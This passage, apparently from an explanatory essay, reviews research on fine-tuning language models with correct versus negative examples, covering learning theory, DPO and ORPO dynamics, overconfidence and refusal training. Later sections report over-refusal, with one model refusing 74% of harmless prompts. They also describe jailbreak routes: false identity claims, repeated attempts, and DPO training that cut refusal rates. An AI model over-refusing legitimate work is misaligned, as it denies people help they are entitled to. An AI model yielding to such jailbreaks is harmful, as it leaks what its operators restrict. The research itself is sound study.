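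One of the paper's examples is also wrong, though the error doesn't affect the theorem. The candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the right set is the even numbers. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that no detector can work for this collection, because the set of all whole numbers fits every number the learner sees. But the learner can name the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. After 12 and 8, it names the multiples of 4. Once 2 appears, it names the even numbers, and its answer never changes after that. A candidate that is too large does no harm if the learner can always choose the smallest one that fits.

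### Correct but narrow

An assistant doesn't need to know the whole rule to behave well. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite sets, a learner that sees only correct examples can eventually produce new items without error. For example, if the correct answers are the multiples of an unknown number, a learner that has seen 12 and 8 can safely produce 20, because the sum of two multiples is also a multiple. The hotel's assistant can likewise pay £37 once it has seen the hotel approve £40.

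Such an assistant may leave out many good answers. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that for most collections, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot both avoid incorrect items and cover all the correct ones. Examples of incorrect items make both possible for every countable collection.

This is more encouraging for SFT than Gold's theorem, because correct answers alone can be enough to avoid bad ones if the developers accept a narrower assistant. Kalavasis and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". But in this setting the model can write about anything, whereas an assistant has to address the user's request, such as a guest asking for £45.

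### Ten safe dishes

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to SFT, in which each prompt can have several correct answers. An unknown rule determines which answers are correct, and each demonstration shows one of them. The learner has to answer new prompts, and any correct answer counts, no matter how often the demonstrator would have chosen it.

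SFT uses maximum likelihood, which means searching the models it can reach for the one that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues proved that this can fail badly even when every demonstration is correct.

Their counterexample works like this. A restaurant trains an assistant to recommend dishes to a regular guest, who is allergic to either nuts or milk. The menu has ten dishes without nuts and eleven without milk, and plain rice is the only dish on both lists. The guest is in fact allergic to milk. The waiter knows this and always recommends the rice. Suppose that training can produce only two assistants:

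- One picks at random from the ten dishes without nuts, so it recommends rice with probability 1/10.
- The other picks at random from the eleven dishes without milk, so it recommends rice with probability 1/11.

After $m$ demonstrations, all of them rice, the likelihoods are $(1/10)^m$ and $(1/11)^m$, so maximum likelihood always chooses the assistant that avoids nuts. That assistant recommends rice one time in ten and a dish containing milk the other nine times. More demonstrations don't help. After 100, the wrong assistant's likelihood is about 13,800 times the other's. With longer lists, the share of correct recommendations can get as close to zero as you like.

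The result depends on allowing only two policies (ways of assigning probabilities to answers), neither of which is "always recommend rice". If that policy were allowed, it would have a likelihood of 1, and the guest would be safe. A real language model can learn to recommend rice every time, so the example doesn't imply that SFT would lead it to poison the guest.

Removing the restriction causes another problem, though. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the learner doesn't know whether "no" is the only correct answer or both are correct. The demonstrator always says "no". If the learner can choose its answer to every prompt separately, it can maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations by reproducing them perfectly and still say "yes" to every new prompt. The learner needs some restriction to generalise, but the wrong one can lead it to wrong answers.

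Maximum likelihood does work when the demonstrator's own policy is among a small number of candidates. With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 correct demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues' bound on the error rate is about 6%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, which is often harder to model than what makes an answer correct.

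Their alternative makes assumptions only about the rules for correctness. The learner starts by giving every possible rule a weight of 1, then repeats three steps for each prompt:

1. For each answer, add up the weights of the rules that make it correct, and give the answer with the largest total.
2. Look at the demonstration, and discard every rule that would make it wrong.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that would make the learner's own answer wrong.

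At the restaurant, rice has a total of 2 and every other dish has at most 1, so the learner recommends rice from the start. It does this without ever finding out which allergy the guest has.

The learner also never finds out whether its own answers were correct. Even so, with $N$ possible rules it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or 19 for a million rules. Because the learner's answer had the largest total, step 2 discards at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The sum of all the weights therefore never rises above $N$. Step 2 never discards the true rule, and the true rule's weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed $N$.

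So the waiter's demonstrations were good enough, and the failure came from the maximum likelihood loss, given the policies available. A better learning algorithm can fix this without negative feedback, but nobody can yet train a language model this way. A straightforward implementation stores a weight for every possible rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

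### Three lifts

A better learner can't help if two situations produce the same demonstrations but need different answers, because the data don't distinguish between them. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case with only three possible answers.

Imagine a building with three lifts and so many floors that most visitors want one nobody has asked for before. Lift 1 may or may not be working:

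- If it works, it goes to every floor. Each floor is also served by either lift 2 or lift 3, in no particular pattern.
- If it is broken, lifts 2 and 3 both go to every floor.

A porter directs visitors using a list that shows whether lift 2 or lift 3 serves each floor when lift 1 is working. The porter follows the same list when lift 1 is broken, so the directions to each floor are always correct and never change. A learner hears these directions and then has to direct visitors to new floors.

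Lift 1 is right for everyone unless it is broken, in which case it is right for nobody. Lifts 2 and 3 are each right for everyone if lift 1 is broken, but otherwise each is wrong for about half of the new floors. If there is a one in three chance that lift 1 is broken, each of the three choices fails with probability 1/3. A million more directions from the porter would not change these probabilities for a floor that nobody has visited yet.

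Now suppose the learner can ask once whether a visitor can take lift 1. It can then send everyone to lift 1 if the answer is yes, or to lift 2 if it is no, and never make another mistake.

Joshi and colleagues' learner can't avoid this problem. With $N$ floors there are $2^N + 1$ possible rules, so its guarantee allows about $N$ mistakes, one per floor.

The learner has to ask about something other than what the porter has just shown, since the answer to that is always yes. It doesn't have to ask about lift 1, and can ask about its own guesses for new floors instead. If it sends someone to lift 2 and the answer is no, lift 1 must be working, because if lift 1 were broken, lift 2 would go to every floor. Ten yes answers in a row for lift 2 would make it almost certain that lift 1 is broken. RL provides this sort of feedback.

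More varied demonstrations could also solve the problem. If the porter chose at random between the lifts that serve a floor, a working lift 1 would come up about half the time, and the chance of ten directions without it would be 1 in 1,024. This may help explain why several different rollouts per prompt improved SFT. But the learner can infer something from the absence of lift 1 only if it knows that the porter varies the directions. People who write demonstrations may avoid a good answer out of habit or to follow a style guide.

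The problems with the refund limit and the cheese preferences also come from the data. A new loss function could favour one rule over another, but only by assuming that one is more likely.

### More correct answers, more examples

Even when demonstrations are sufficient, learning can require very many of them. Hanneke and colleagues proved that if each prompt has at most $\ell$ correct answers and the problem is learnable from demonstrations, the number needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ grows at most like $(1/\varepsilon)^\ell$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that in the worst case it grows that fast. In that case, cutting the error rate to a tenth takes about 100 times as many demonstrations with two correct answers per prompt, 1,000 times with three and 100,000 times with five. With yes-or-no replies, or with a full list of the correct answers to each training prompt, it takes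 only about ten times as many examples.

The hard case for two answers can be pictured as a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where each square is a prompt. Both answers are correct outside one hidden column, where answer 1 can be wrong, and one hidden row, where answer 2 can be wrong. The demonstrator has tossed a coin for each square to choose an answer, and that answer is always correct, even in the hidden row and column. Since the coin tosses don't depend on where the row and column are, the demonstrations give no information about their location.

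In a square that the learner hasn't seen, answer 1 is wrong if the square is in the hidden column (a 1 in 50 chance) and the coin chose answer 2 (a 1 in 2 chance). Answer 1 therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, and answer 2 is at least as likely to be wrong. The learner can only do better by seeing more of the 2,500 squares. A grid where the chance of error is 0.1% has 500 by 500 squares, or 250,000, which is 100 times as many.

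On the smaller grid, a learner that proposes answer 1 and receives feedback on whether it is correct will find the hidden column after about 100 tries on average. It can then use answer 2 in that column and answer 1 everywhere else, and it will be wrong in at most one square.

Hanneke and colleagues stress that the exponent applies to the worst problems, and that others of the same complexity need far fewer demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues point out that a maths question can have millions of correct solutions with different wording. If the exponent were in the millions for ordinary prompts, SFT would never have taught a model anything, so these prompts must be among the easier problems.

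### What a pretrained model already knows

All of these theorems start with a list of possible rules and require the learner to succeed whichever one is true, even if it is implausible. Pretraining exposes a model to many refund policies, so the model doesn't treat all the rules as equally likely. If it can rule out "any amount", the remaining rules all have tell-tales, and approved refunds are enough to find the limit. In Joshi and colleagues' setting, narrowing a million rules to 16 lowers the maximum number of mistakes from 19 to 4. They leave open how much pretraining helps in practice.

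Pretraining also provides negative examples, because text from the internet includes fact-checks, marked homework, corrections and angry replies to bad advice. Karbasi and colleagues leave these out when they model pretraining as a stream of correct statements. A model can learn from such examples, without fine-tuning, that giving sleeping pills to a neighbour's dog is wrong. Hamdan and Yuret's experiment with wrong answers to science questions also suggests that models can learn this way.

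Karbasi and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers, and even a little human feedback helped them considerably. The paper presents its theorems as formal validation of these findings, which goes too far. Those models may simply have been too weak for the task, and today's are far stronger, whereas Gold's obstacle doesn't get smaller as models improve. The paper also describes SelfCheckGPT, which needs no labelled errors. It samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the model is making things up. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only detectors that eventually stop making mistakes, and a detector can be useful even if it still makes some.

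The theorems matter more for choices that are particular to a developer. A model can't learn from general text that this hotel's refund limit is £50 and not £60, or how much of a plot this bookshop considers a spoiler. Negative examples help here only if they are close enough to the boundary. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) considers a verifier that rejects only items outside a larger set around the target, so it never rejects wrong items that fall inside that set. With such rejections, learning still requires Angluin's condition. If the hotel's manager objects when the assistant insults a guest but never comments on the size of a refund, the assistant will learn to be polite but won't learn the refund limit.

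## Does training on good answers make bad ones more likely?

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, on conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. They trained it only on the preferred replies and recorded the probability of both replies. The preferred replies became more likely, but so did the rejected ones. Some rejected replies ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

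This pilot study is about what an actual training run does with correct answers, while the theorems about refunds and lifts concern what an ideal learner could infer from them. The two kinds of reply can become more likely together because they share parameters. Hong and colleagues attribute the result to the SFT loss having no penalty for tokens outside the reference answer, which isn't quite right because each step lowers the logit of every competing token.

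### How a bad answer gains probability

Suppose someone asks how hot chicken should be in the middle before it is safe to eat. A pretrained model might give the right answer, 74°C, or a dangerous one, 44°C, or it might carry on with another question about cooking. It starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Each response has a parameter of its own, but the two temperatures also share one, which stands for whatever makes the model reply to a question with an answer. SFT on the right answer, in steps of size 1, then does this:

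| Response | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74°C (the reference) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 44°C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.045 |
| Another question | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The probability of the dangerous answer almost triples in the first step. Its own parameter falls by 0.05, but the shared parameter rises by 0.90, because at this point training mostly teaches the model to answer at all. Once the model has learned that, the shared parameter hardly moves and the dangerous answer becomes less likely. It takes seven steps to fall below its starting probability.

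Yi Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that develops earlier work with Danica Sutherland, gives a general formula for such effects. If the model trains on example $u$ with step size $\eta$, the log-probabilities for another example $o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u).$$

$G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the reference answer. $K$ measures how much the two examples depend on the same parameters in the same way, and $A$ accounts for probabilities adding up to 1. An answer's probability rises along with the reference's when $K$ is large, and only falls when $K$ is close to zero. $G$ shrinks as the model learns the reference, so the upward effect weakens.

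To test this, Ren fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the likelihood of 14 kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the reference answer became more likely at first and less likely later, much like the 44°C answer. Strings of random words became less likely from the start. Good answers to prompts outside the training set kept becoming more likely for longer than unrelated sentences from ChatGPT did. This also fits the formula, because those answers resemble the reference answers more than the ChatGPT sentences do.

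The rise in Hong and colleagues' pilot may therefore belong to an early phase that longer training would reverse. But in Ren's experiments, one kind of bad response kept becoming more likely throughout training. When the model trained on the answer to question B, it also became more likely to give that answer to question A. Training on A's answer contributed to this because the two answers were similar, and training on B's own example added to it. Ren hypothesizes that this could explain some hallucinations, such as code that imports an "fscore" function that the library doesn't have, because the name was common in forum posts about a related score.

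The pilot is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Both replies in each pair continue the same conversation, so a model that learns to write like an assistant should assign both a higher probability. The result shows that SFT didn't teach this small model to tell better replies from worse ones, but not that SFT made the model more harmful.

### Three penalties

Unlikelihood training adds a cost for each token $c$ that the model shouldn't produce:

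$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log\left(1 - \pi(c \mid x)\right).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives "44" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Researchers first used this loss to stop models from repeating themselves, where the unwanted tokens are those that appeared recently in the text. For other faults, someone has to say which tokens are bad.

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) to penalise whole answers during SFT. They take $P(y)$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and convert it to odds, $P/(1-P)$. With a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

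$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right).$$

If $P$ is 0.6 for the 74°C answer and 0.5 for the dangerous 44°C answer, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the penalty is 0.51 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If $P$ for the 44°C answer falls to 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.15. A small $\lambda$ of 0.25 was enough for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, to win 72% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, against 48% after SFT and 51% after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO result may be a weak baseline, though, because Hong and colleagues' attempt to train Llama 2 with DPO produced output that they couldn't evaluate.

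DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is the best known of these methods. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to learn from preference pairs without a reward model or RL. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the result of SFT:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

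The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.63 if the preferred answer doubles in probability and the rejected one halves. It also falls to 0.63 if the preferred answer halves in probability and the rejected one drops to an eighth of its starting probability, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. The loss can therefore fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely.

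### Learning only from wrong answers

All three methods use good answers as well as bad ones, so they don't show how much the bad ones contribute. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately. Models wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 maths problems, and a program marked them. One copy of each model was trained only to make its correct answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely.

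Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% of the test problems at the first attempt after training only on its own incorrect answers, and 93.9% after training with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm that uses both correct and incorrect answers. Training only on its own correct answers didn't improve it at all. The same method helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the first attempt but made its answers less varied. When the researchers allowed more than eight attempts per problem and counted any success, that model did worse than before training.

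This is puzzling because the two goals are mathematically the same. If the correct answers have a total probability of $C$, the wrong ones have $1 - C$, so raising the first total and lowering the second give identical gradients on average. The difference probably comes from learning from a few samples at a time. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, each with a probability of 0.45, and a wrong one with 0.10. If a rollout uses the first method, one training step of size 1 on it raises that method's logit by 0.55 and lowers the other's by 0.45, making the first 2.7 times as likely as the second. A step on a wrong rollout raises both correct methods' logits by 0.45, so they remain equally likely. Training on correct rollouts therefore favors whichever method was sampled first, and continues to do so after the model has solved the problem, while training on wrong rollouts stops once the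 model makes no more mistakes.

The experiment also depended heavily on what the model could already do. Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and in that mode it solved 94.5% of the problems before training. The researchers trained it with the mode turned off, so learning from its mistakes mostly brought out an ability it already had. Zhu and colleagues say the method refines existing knowledge and doesn't introduce new behaviour.

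### Mistakes as demonstrations

A model can also learn about its mistakes through the ordinary SFT loss. In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with models that answer questions about images. They compared each model's description of an image with a correct one and turned the errors into new questions with correct answers. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, the new data included "Is this a travel book?" with the answer "Yes" and "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer "No".

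They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, on 10,000 images with this method, with plain SFT and with several versions of DPO. These are the total changes in score on three groups of benchmarks, for one of their three image sets:

| Training | Questions about images | General comprehension | Avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT on correct descriptions | −1.8 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| DPO, correct description against the model's own | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
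| Best of two other DPO methods | +1.5 | +2.4 | +9.6 |
| SFT with corrected mistakes | +2.3 | +4.6 | +11.8 |

SFT with the corrected mistakes also did better on most of the totals for the other image sets. The new questions gave the model more text to learn from, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, and DPO was still better at preventing the very worst responses. Even so, this result makes it hard to argue that negative feedback requires a different loss. Gekhman and colleagues' results with relabelled facts also suggest that it doesn't.

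### The model's own answers as negatives

Finding mistakes requires a reference and a way to check answers against it. Some researchers skip this step and always treat the model's own answer as worse than the demonstration. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a 2024 method, pairs each demonstration with the model's own answer to the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the demonstration.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, arrived at nearly the same method from another direction. They train a reward model to score the demonstrations above the model's answers, update the model to earn higher scores, and repeat. They tried it on the preferred replies from the dataset in Hong and colleagues' pilot. On new conversations, plain SFT gave the rejected replies more probability than the preferred ones, while both versions of the new method favoured the preferred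 replies. None of the models had seen a rejected reply. (Li and colleagues compare total probabilities, which fall as replies get longer, so differences in length could account for part of this.)

Li and colleagues' method also leaves some probability on other answers. If the original model finds three answers equally likely and one of them is in the demonstrations, SFT that runs for long enough gives that answer all the probability. With a maximum reward of $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, their method stops at $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, which is 79% when $R/\beta$ is 2.

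Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, turn the same idea into a simple classification task. Let $\pi_t$ be the copy of the model that wrote the answer $y'$, and let $d(y) = \beta \log\left(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)\right)$. Leaving out an adjustable constant, the loss for a demonstration $y^*$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma(d(y^*)) - \log\left(1 - \sigma(d(y'))\right).$$

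In effect, the model learns to tell human answers from its own. Xiao and colleagues report that this method outperforms SFT and SPIN, and on some maths and coding tests also outperforms DPO, which uses preference labels.

These negatives contain less information than they seem to. On the first training step they have no effect on average, as with SFT on a model's own unfiltered answers. They only matter once the model has moved away from the copy that generated them. The method also can't distinguish a bad answer from a good one that differs from the demonstration, so it would make the model less likely to suggest either a friendly chat with the neighbour or sleeping pills for the dog. It seems to get more out of the demonstrations, but it can't settle questions that they leave open.

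### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, and the training program doesn't control which ones. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and the last one is the rejected answer. One gradient step of size 1 to lower its log-probability changes them to about 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. The rejected answer lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely answer gained nine, mostly from the other two. If the preferred answer started at 0.25, the step made it less likely.

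Ren calls this the squeezing effect and proves part of it for a simplified model. The rejected answer's probability always falls, and that of the most likely remaining answer always rises. The other answers' probabilities tend to fall too, especially if the model already strongly favours one answer. The effect is greatest for rejected answers that the model would hardly ever give. A step against an answer's log-probability lowers its logit by $1 - p$, which is almost 1 for a very unlikely answer. The unlikelihood penalty lowers it by only $p$, so its effect shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. In models that handle images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the squeezing effect to the uncontrolled size of the updates from such "easy negatives", not to preference training itself.

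Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

A number line shows how this can happen. "Never" is at −2, "No" is at −1 and "Yes" is at +1, and the model scores each word by how well it matches the model's current position on the line. "No" lies in the positive direction from "Never", so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves it in that direction. The score for "Never" falls, the score for "No" falls by less, and the score for "Yes" rises. DPO's loss goes down because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened. Razin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in real models, which represent words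 with thousands of numbers. The preferred answer's probability tends to fall when the two answers have similar representations, because most of what they share cancels out.

They then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

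When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers the model represented most differently, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT term to the loss, as ORPO does, also prevented the drop but raised the rates less.

This seems to conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that plausible mistakes teach a model more than irrelevant ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) even trains a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. But a useful negative can be close to the good answer in one respect and far from it in another. The model might well give the 44°C answer, which differs from the right answer in the respect that matters. Two polite refusals don't differ in any way that matters, so training on such a pair teaches the model a distinction it shouldn't learn.

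### Confident mistakes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different worry in *The Alignment Paradox*, that preference training makes models overconfident. They tested Tülu 3 on 22,267 factual questions at each stage of its training and counted an answer as confident if the average probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. The number of confident wrong answers rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RL.

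The number of confident right answers grew as well, so it helps to see both:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RL | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness at every stage, but the largest relative jump came with SFT, when the number of confident errors quadrupled and their share doubled. Huang and colleagues mainly blame DPO, whose loss keeps falling however wide the gap between two answers grows. The SFT loss also keeps falling as the reference answer becomes more likely, and reaches zero only when that answer has a probability of 1.

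Repeated DPO made Mistral-7B worse. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass through the data to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. The researchers then capped the gap between the two answers in each pair, so that a pair stops affecting the model once the gap reaches the cap. They set a lower cap where the original model was unsure. With the cap, there were 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and accuracy didn't change. Few developers would run DPO for eight passes, and after a single pass the cap made little difference. The exact counts are also somewhat uncertain. The paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model, perhaps because the prompts differed.

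### Are prohibitions better in principle?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, goes further than the other supporters of negative feedback, arguing that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. The paper presents no new experiments. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture what people prefer, because the better answer depends on who is asking, why, and many qualities that trade off against each other. In this view, a model trained on comparisons learns surface features instead, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng considers errors easier to define because they are separate and checkable, and a false statement is false in any context. Cheng also argues that each prohibition permanently removes some answers, so after enough of them, nearly everything left is acceptable.

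Cheng bases this on Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. That is true, and the hotel's rejected £51 refund was one such counterexample. But an approved £50 refund is also a counterexample, because it rules out every limit below £50. Both kinds of example refute some rules and are consistent with others.

Cheng's main evidence is Zhu and colleagues' result with wrong maths answers. Maths fits poorly with the idea of a finite list of errors, since a sum has one right answer and endlessly many wrong ones. A program that can mark answers wrong can also mark them right, and on average the two signals push the model in the same direction. The advantage of the wrong answers in that experiment most likely came from how training sampled them, which is unrelated to Popper's ideas. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, in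 which a model criticises its answers against written principles, but the model then rewrites those answers, and the rewritten answers are positive examples.

Written prohibitions never bring an answer back, but training can. The Llama model began to comply after it learned to prefer some refusals to others. Some prohibitions also depend on context. Cheng lists revealing private information among the violations that developers can enumerate, but whether giving out a phone number is harmful depends on whose it is and who wants it.

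Cheng makes the testable prediction that more capable models will give shorter, denser answers because they know more about what to leave out. The only support so far is an informal impression of a few models. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This is more reasonable than the general position, because an assistant could obey every prohibition on Cheng's list by apologising and declining every request. It has to learn to be useful from something else.

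## Do refusals taught on listed requests extend to new ones?

The bookshop wants its list of refusals to teach the assistant to refuse anyone who is trying to find out the ending. But the list is equally consistent with the rule "refuse requests that look like these", just as the cheese demonstrations were consistent with more than one value.

The two rules give different results on new requests. A model that judges requests by their appearance will write the confession for the customer who claims to be the book's editor, and it may also refuse to name the author, so the same mistake can cause both a jailbreak and an over-refusal. To correct it, the list needs requests whose appearance doesn't match their aim, such as harmless questions that sound like requests for spoilers.

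### Thirty million ways to ask

Suppose 50 facts would spoil the novel, and people can ask for each of them in 200 wordings, 30 languages and 100 contexts, such as a school essay or a book club. That makes 50 × 200 × 30 × 100, or 30 million requests, and each additional language adds another million. A list of 3,000 refusals covers one in 10,000 of the original 30 million.

Nobody could write a demonstration for every request a model should refuse, but the model might not need them all. Each demonstration combines a fact, a wording, a language and a context, so 200 well-chosen demonstrations could include every option for each at least once. Those 200 might be enough if the model treats a translated request like the original and handles the other variations the same way, but it would need 30 million if it had to see every combination. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

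A customer can also keep trying. If the model refuses each attempt with 99% probability and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A refusal rate of 99.9% lowers this to about 10%, but the chance rises to about 63% again over 1,000 attempts. To keep the risk below 1% over 100 attempts, the model would have to refuse 99.99% of the time.

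In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. If the model always fails on the same 1% of requests and never on the others, repeating a request achieves nothing. Testing each request once can't show whether failures occur independently on each attempt or always on the same requests. It gives a fair idea of what ordinary customers will experience, but not of what a determined customer can get the model to do.

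### A few hundred refusals

Short lists work better on plain requests than the counting suggests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5.

Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Even 100 examples helped, and 500 to 1,000 made the model much safer without noticeably lowering its scores on general tests. The test instructions came from other sources, so the safer behavior extended beyond the requests used in training.

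The form of the requests still mattered. The model complied with harmful instructions more often when the researchers trained it on harmful questions than when they trained it on the same requests written as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would argue for the claim when told to. It had apparently learned the right judgement in pretraining but did not apply it to instructions.

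With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that included questions like how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the data had too few harmless requests that sound harmful. They didn't test jailbreaks and expected expert attackers to find some.

### What to put on the list

Later work has tried to choose the examples more carefully. *STAR-1* (2025) reduces 529,816 harmful instructions in eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, to about 1,000 examples while keeping the categories varied. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), such variety helped, but the number of examples mattered much more. The average harmfulness score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 1.32 with 150 spread over the categories of harm. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 and 0.53 respectively.

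*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for DPO. More data made attacks less successful, while adding topics or attack styles had no significant effect overall. Results differed much more between attack styles than between topics, which suggests that the models handled new subjects better than new ways of asking.

Models can still answer harmfully more often in categories of harm that their training data rarely covers. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), rare categories made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The rate of harmful answers was 29.7% in these categories and 16.5% in the common ones. Training on the same examples in stages cut the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, so how developers use a set of examples can also affect how much a model learns from it.

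A request's style can matter as much as its subject. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) describes fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 instructions that asked for either lists or poems, with 50 safety examples mixed in. Only safety examples in the same style as the other instructions fully preserved the model's safety in both cases. This is consistent with the model's refusals depending partly on how a request is styled.

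### Refusing politics

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested the difference between a rule and a resemblance more directly. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They trained it on about 40,000 refusals, all of political requests, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
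|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts refused because they sound harmful | 2% | 74% |

A model whose refusal training covered only political requests almost stopped giving unsafe answers on any topic. But it also refused three quarters of the harmless prompts, so it had mostly learned to refuse whatever sounded dangerous. The general safety tests don't measure this over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on them.

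Over-refusal on that scale can be avoided. López-Ávila and colleagues quote the published results of ThinkSafe, a similar method that trains on general harmful requests and also on harmless ones. On average, 5.6% of its answers were unsafe on the same three tests, and it refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

They then added harmless counterparts to some of the political requests, on the same subject but with a different purpose. For these examples, the training kept the model close to its original probabilities instead of using the ordinary SFT loss. Adding about 5,000 of them lowered over-refusal on new counterparts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also lowered refusals of the matching harmful requests from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same subject better than it had from tens of thousands of harmful examples alone. However, the new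 pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so these results may not extend to an attacker's requests.

The way developers build a list can also leave gaps in it. In this study the model wrote its own refusals, with an added instruction to refuse, and a second model checked them. The first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 requests, about a fifth of the total. A simpler procedure would have dropped these requests, which are the ones the model is worst at refusing. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 requests without an acceptable refusal.

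### A rewording that wasn't on the list

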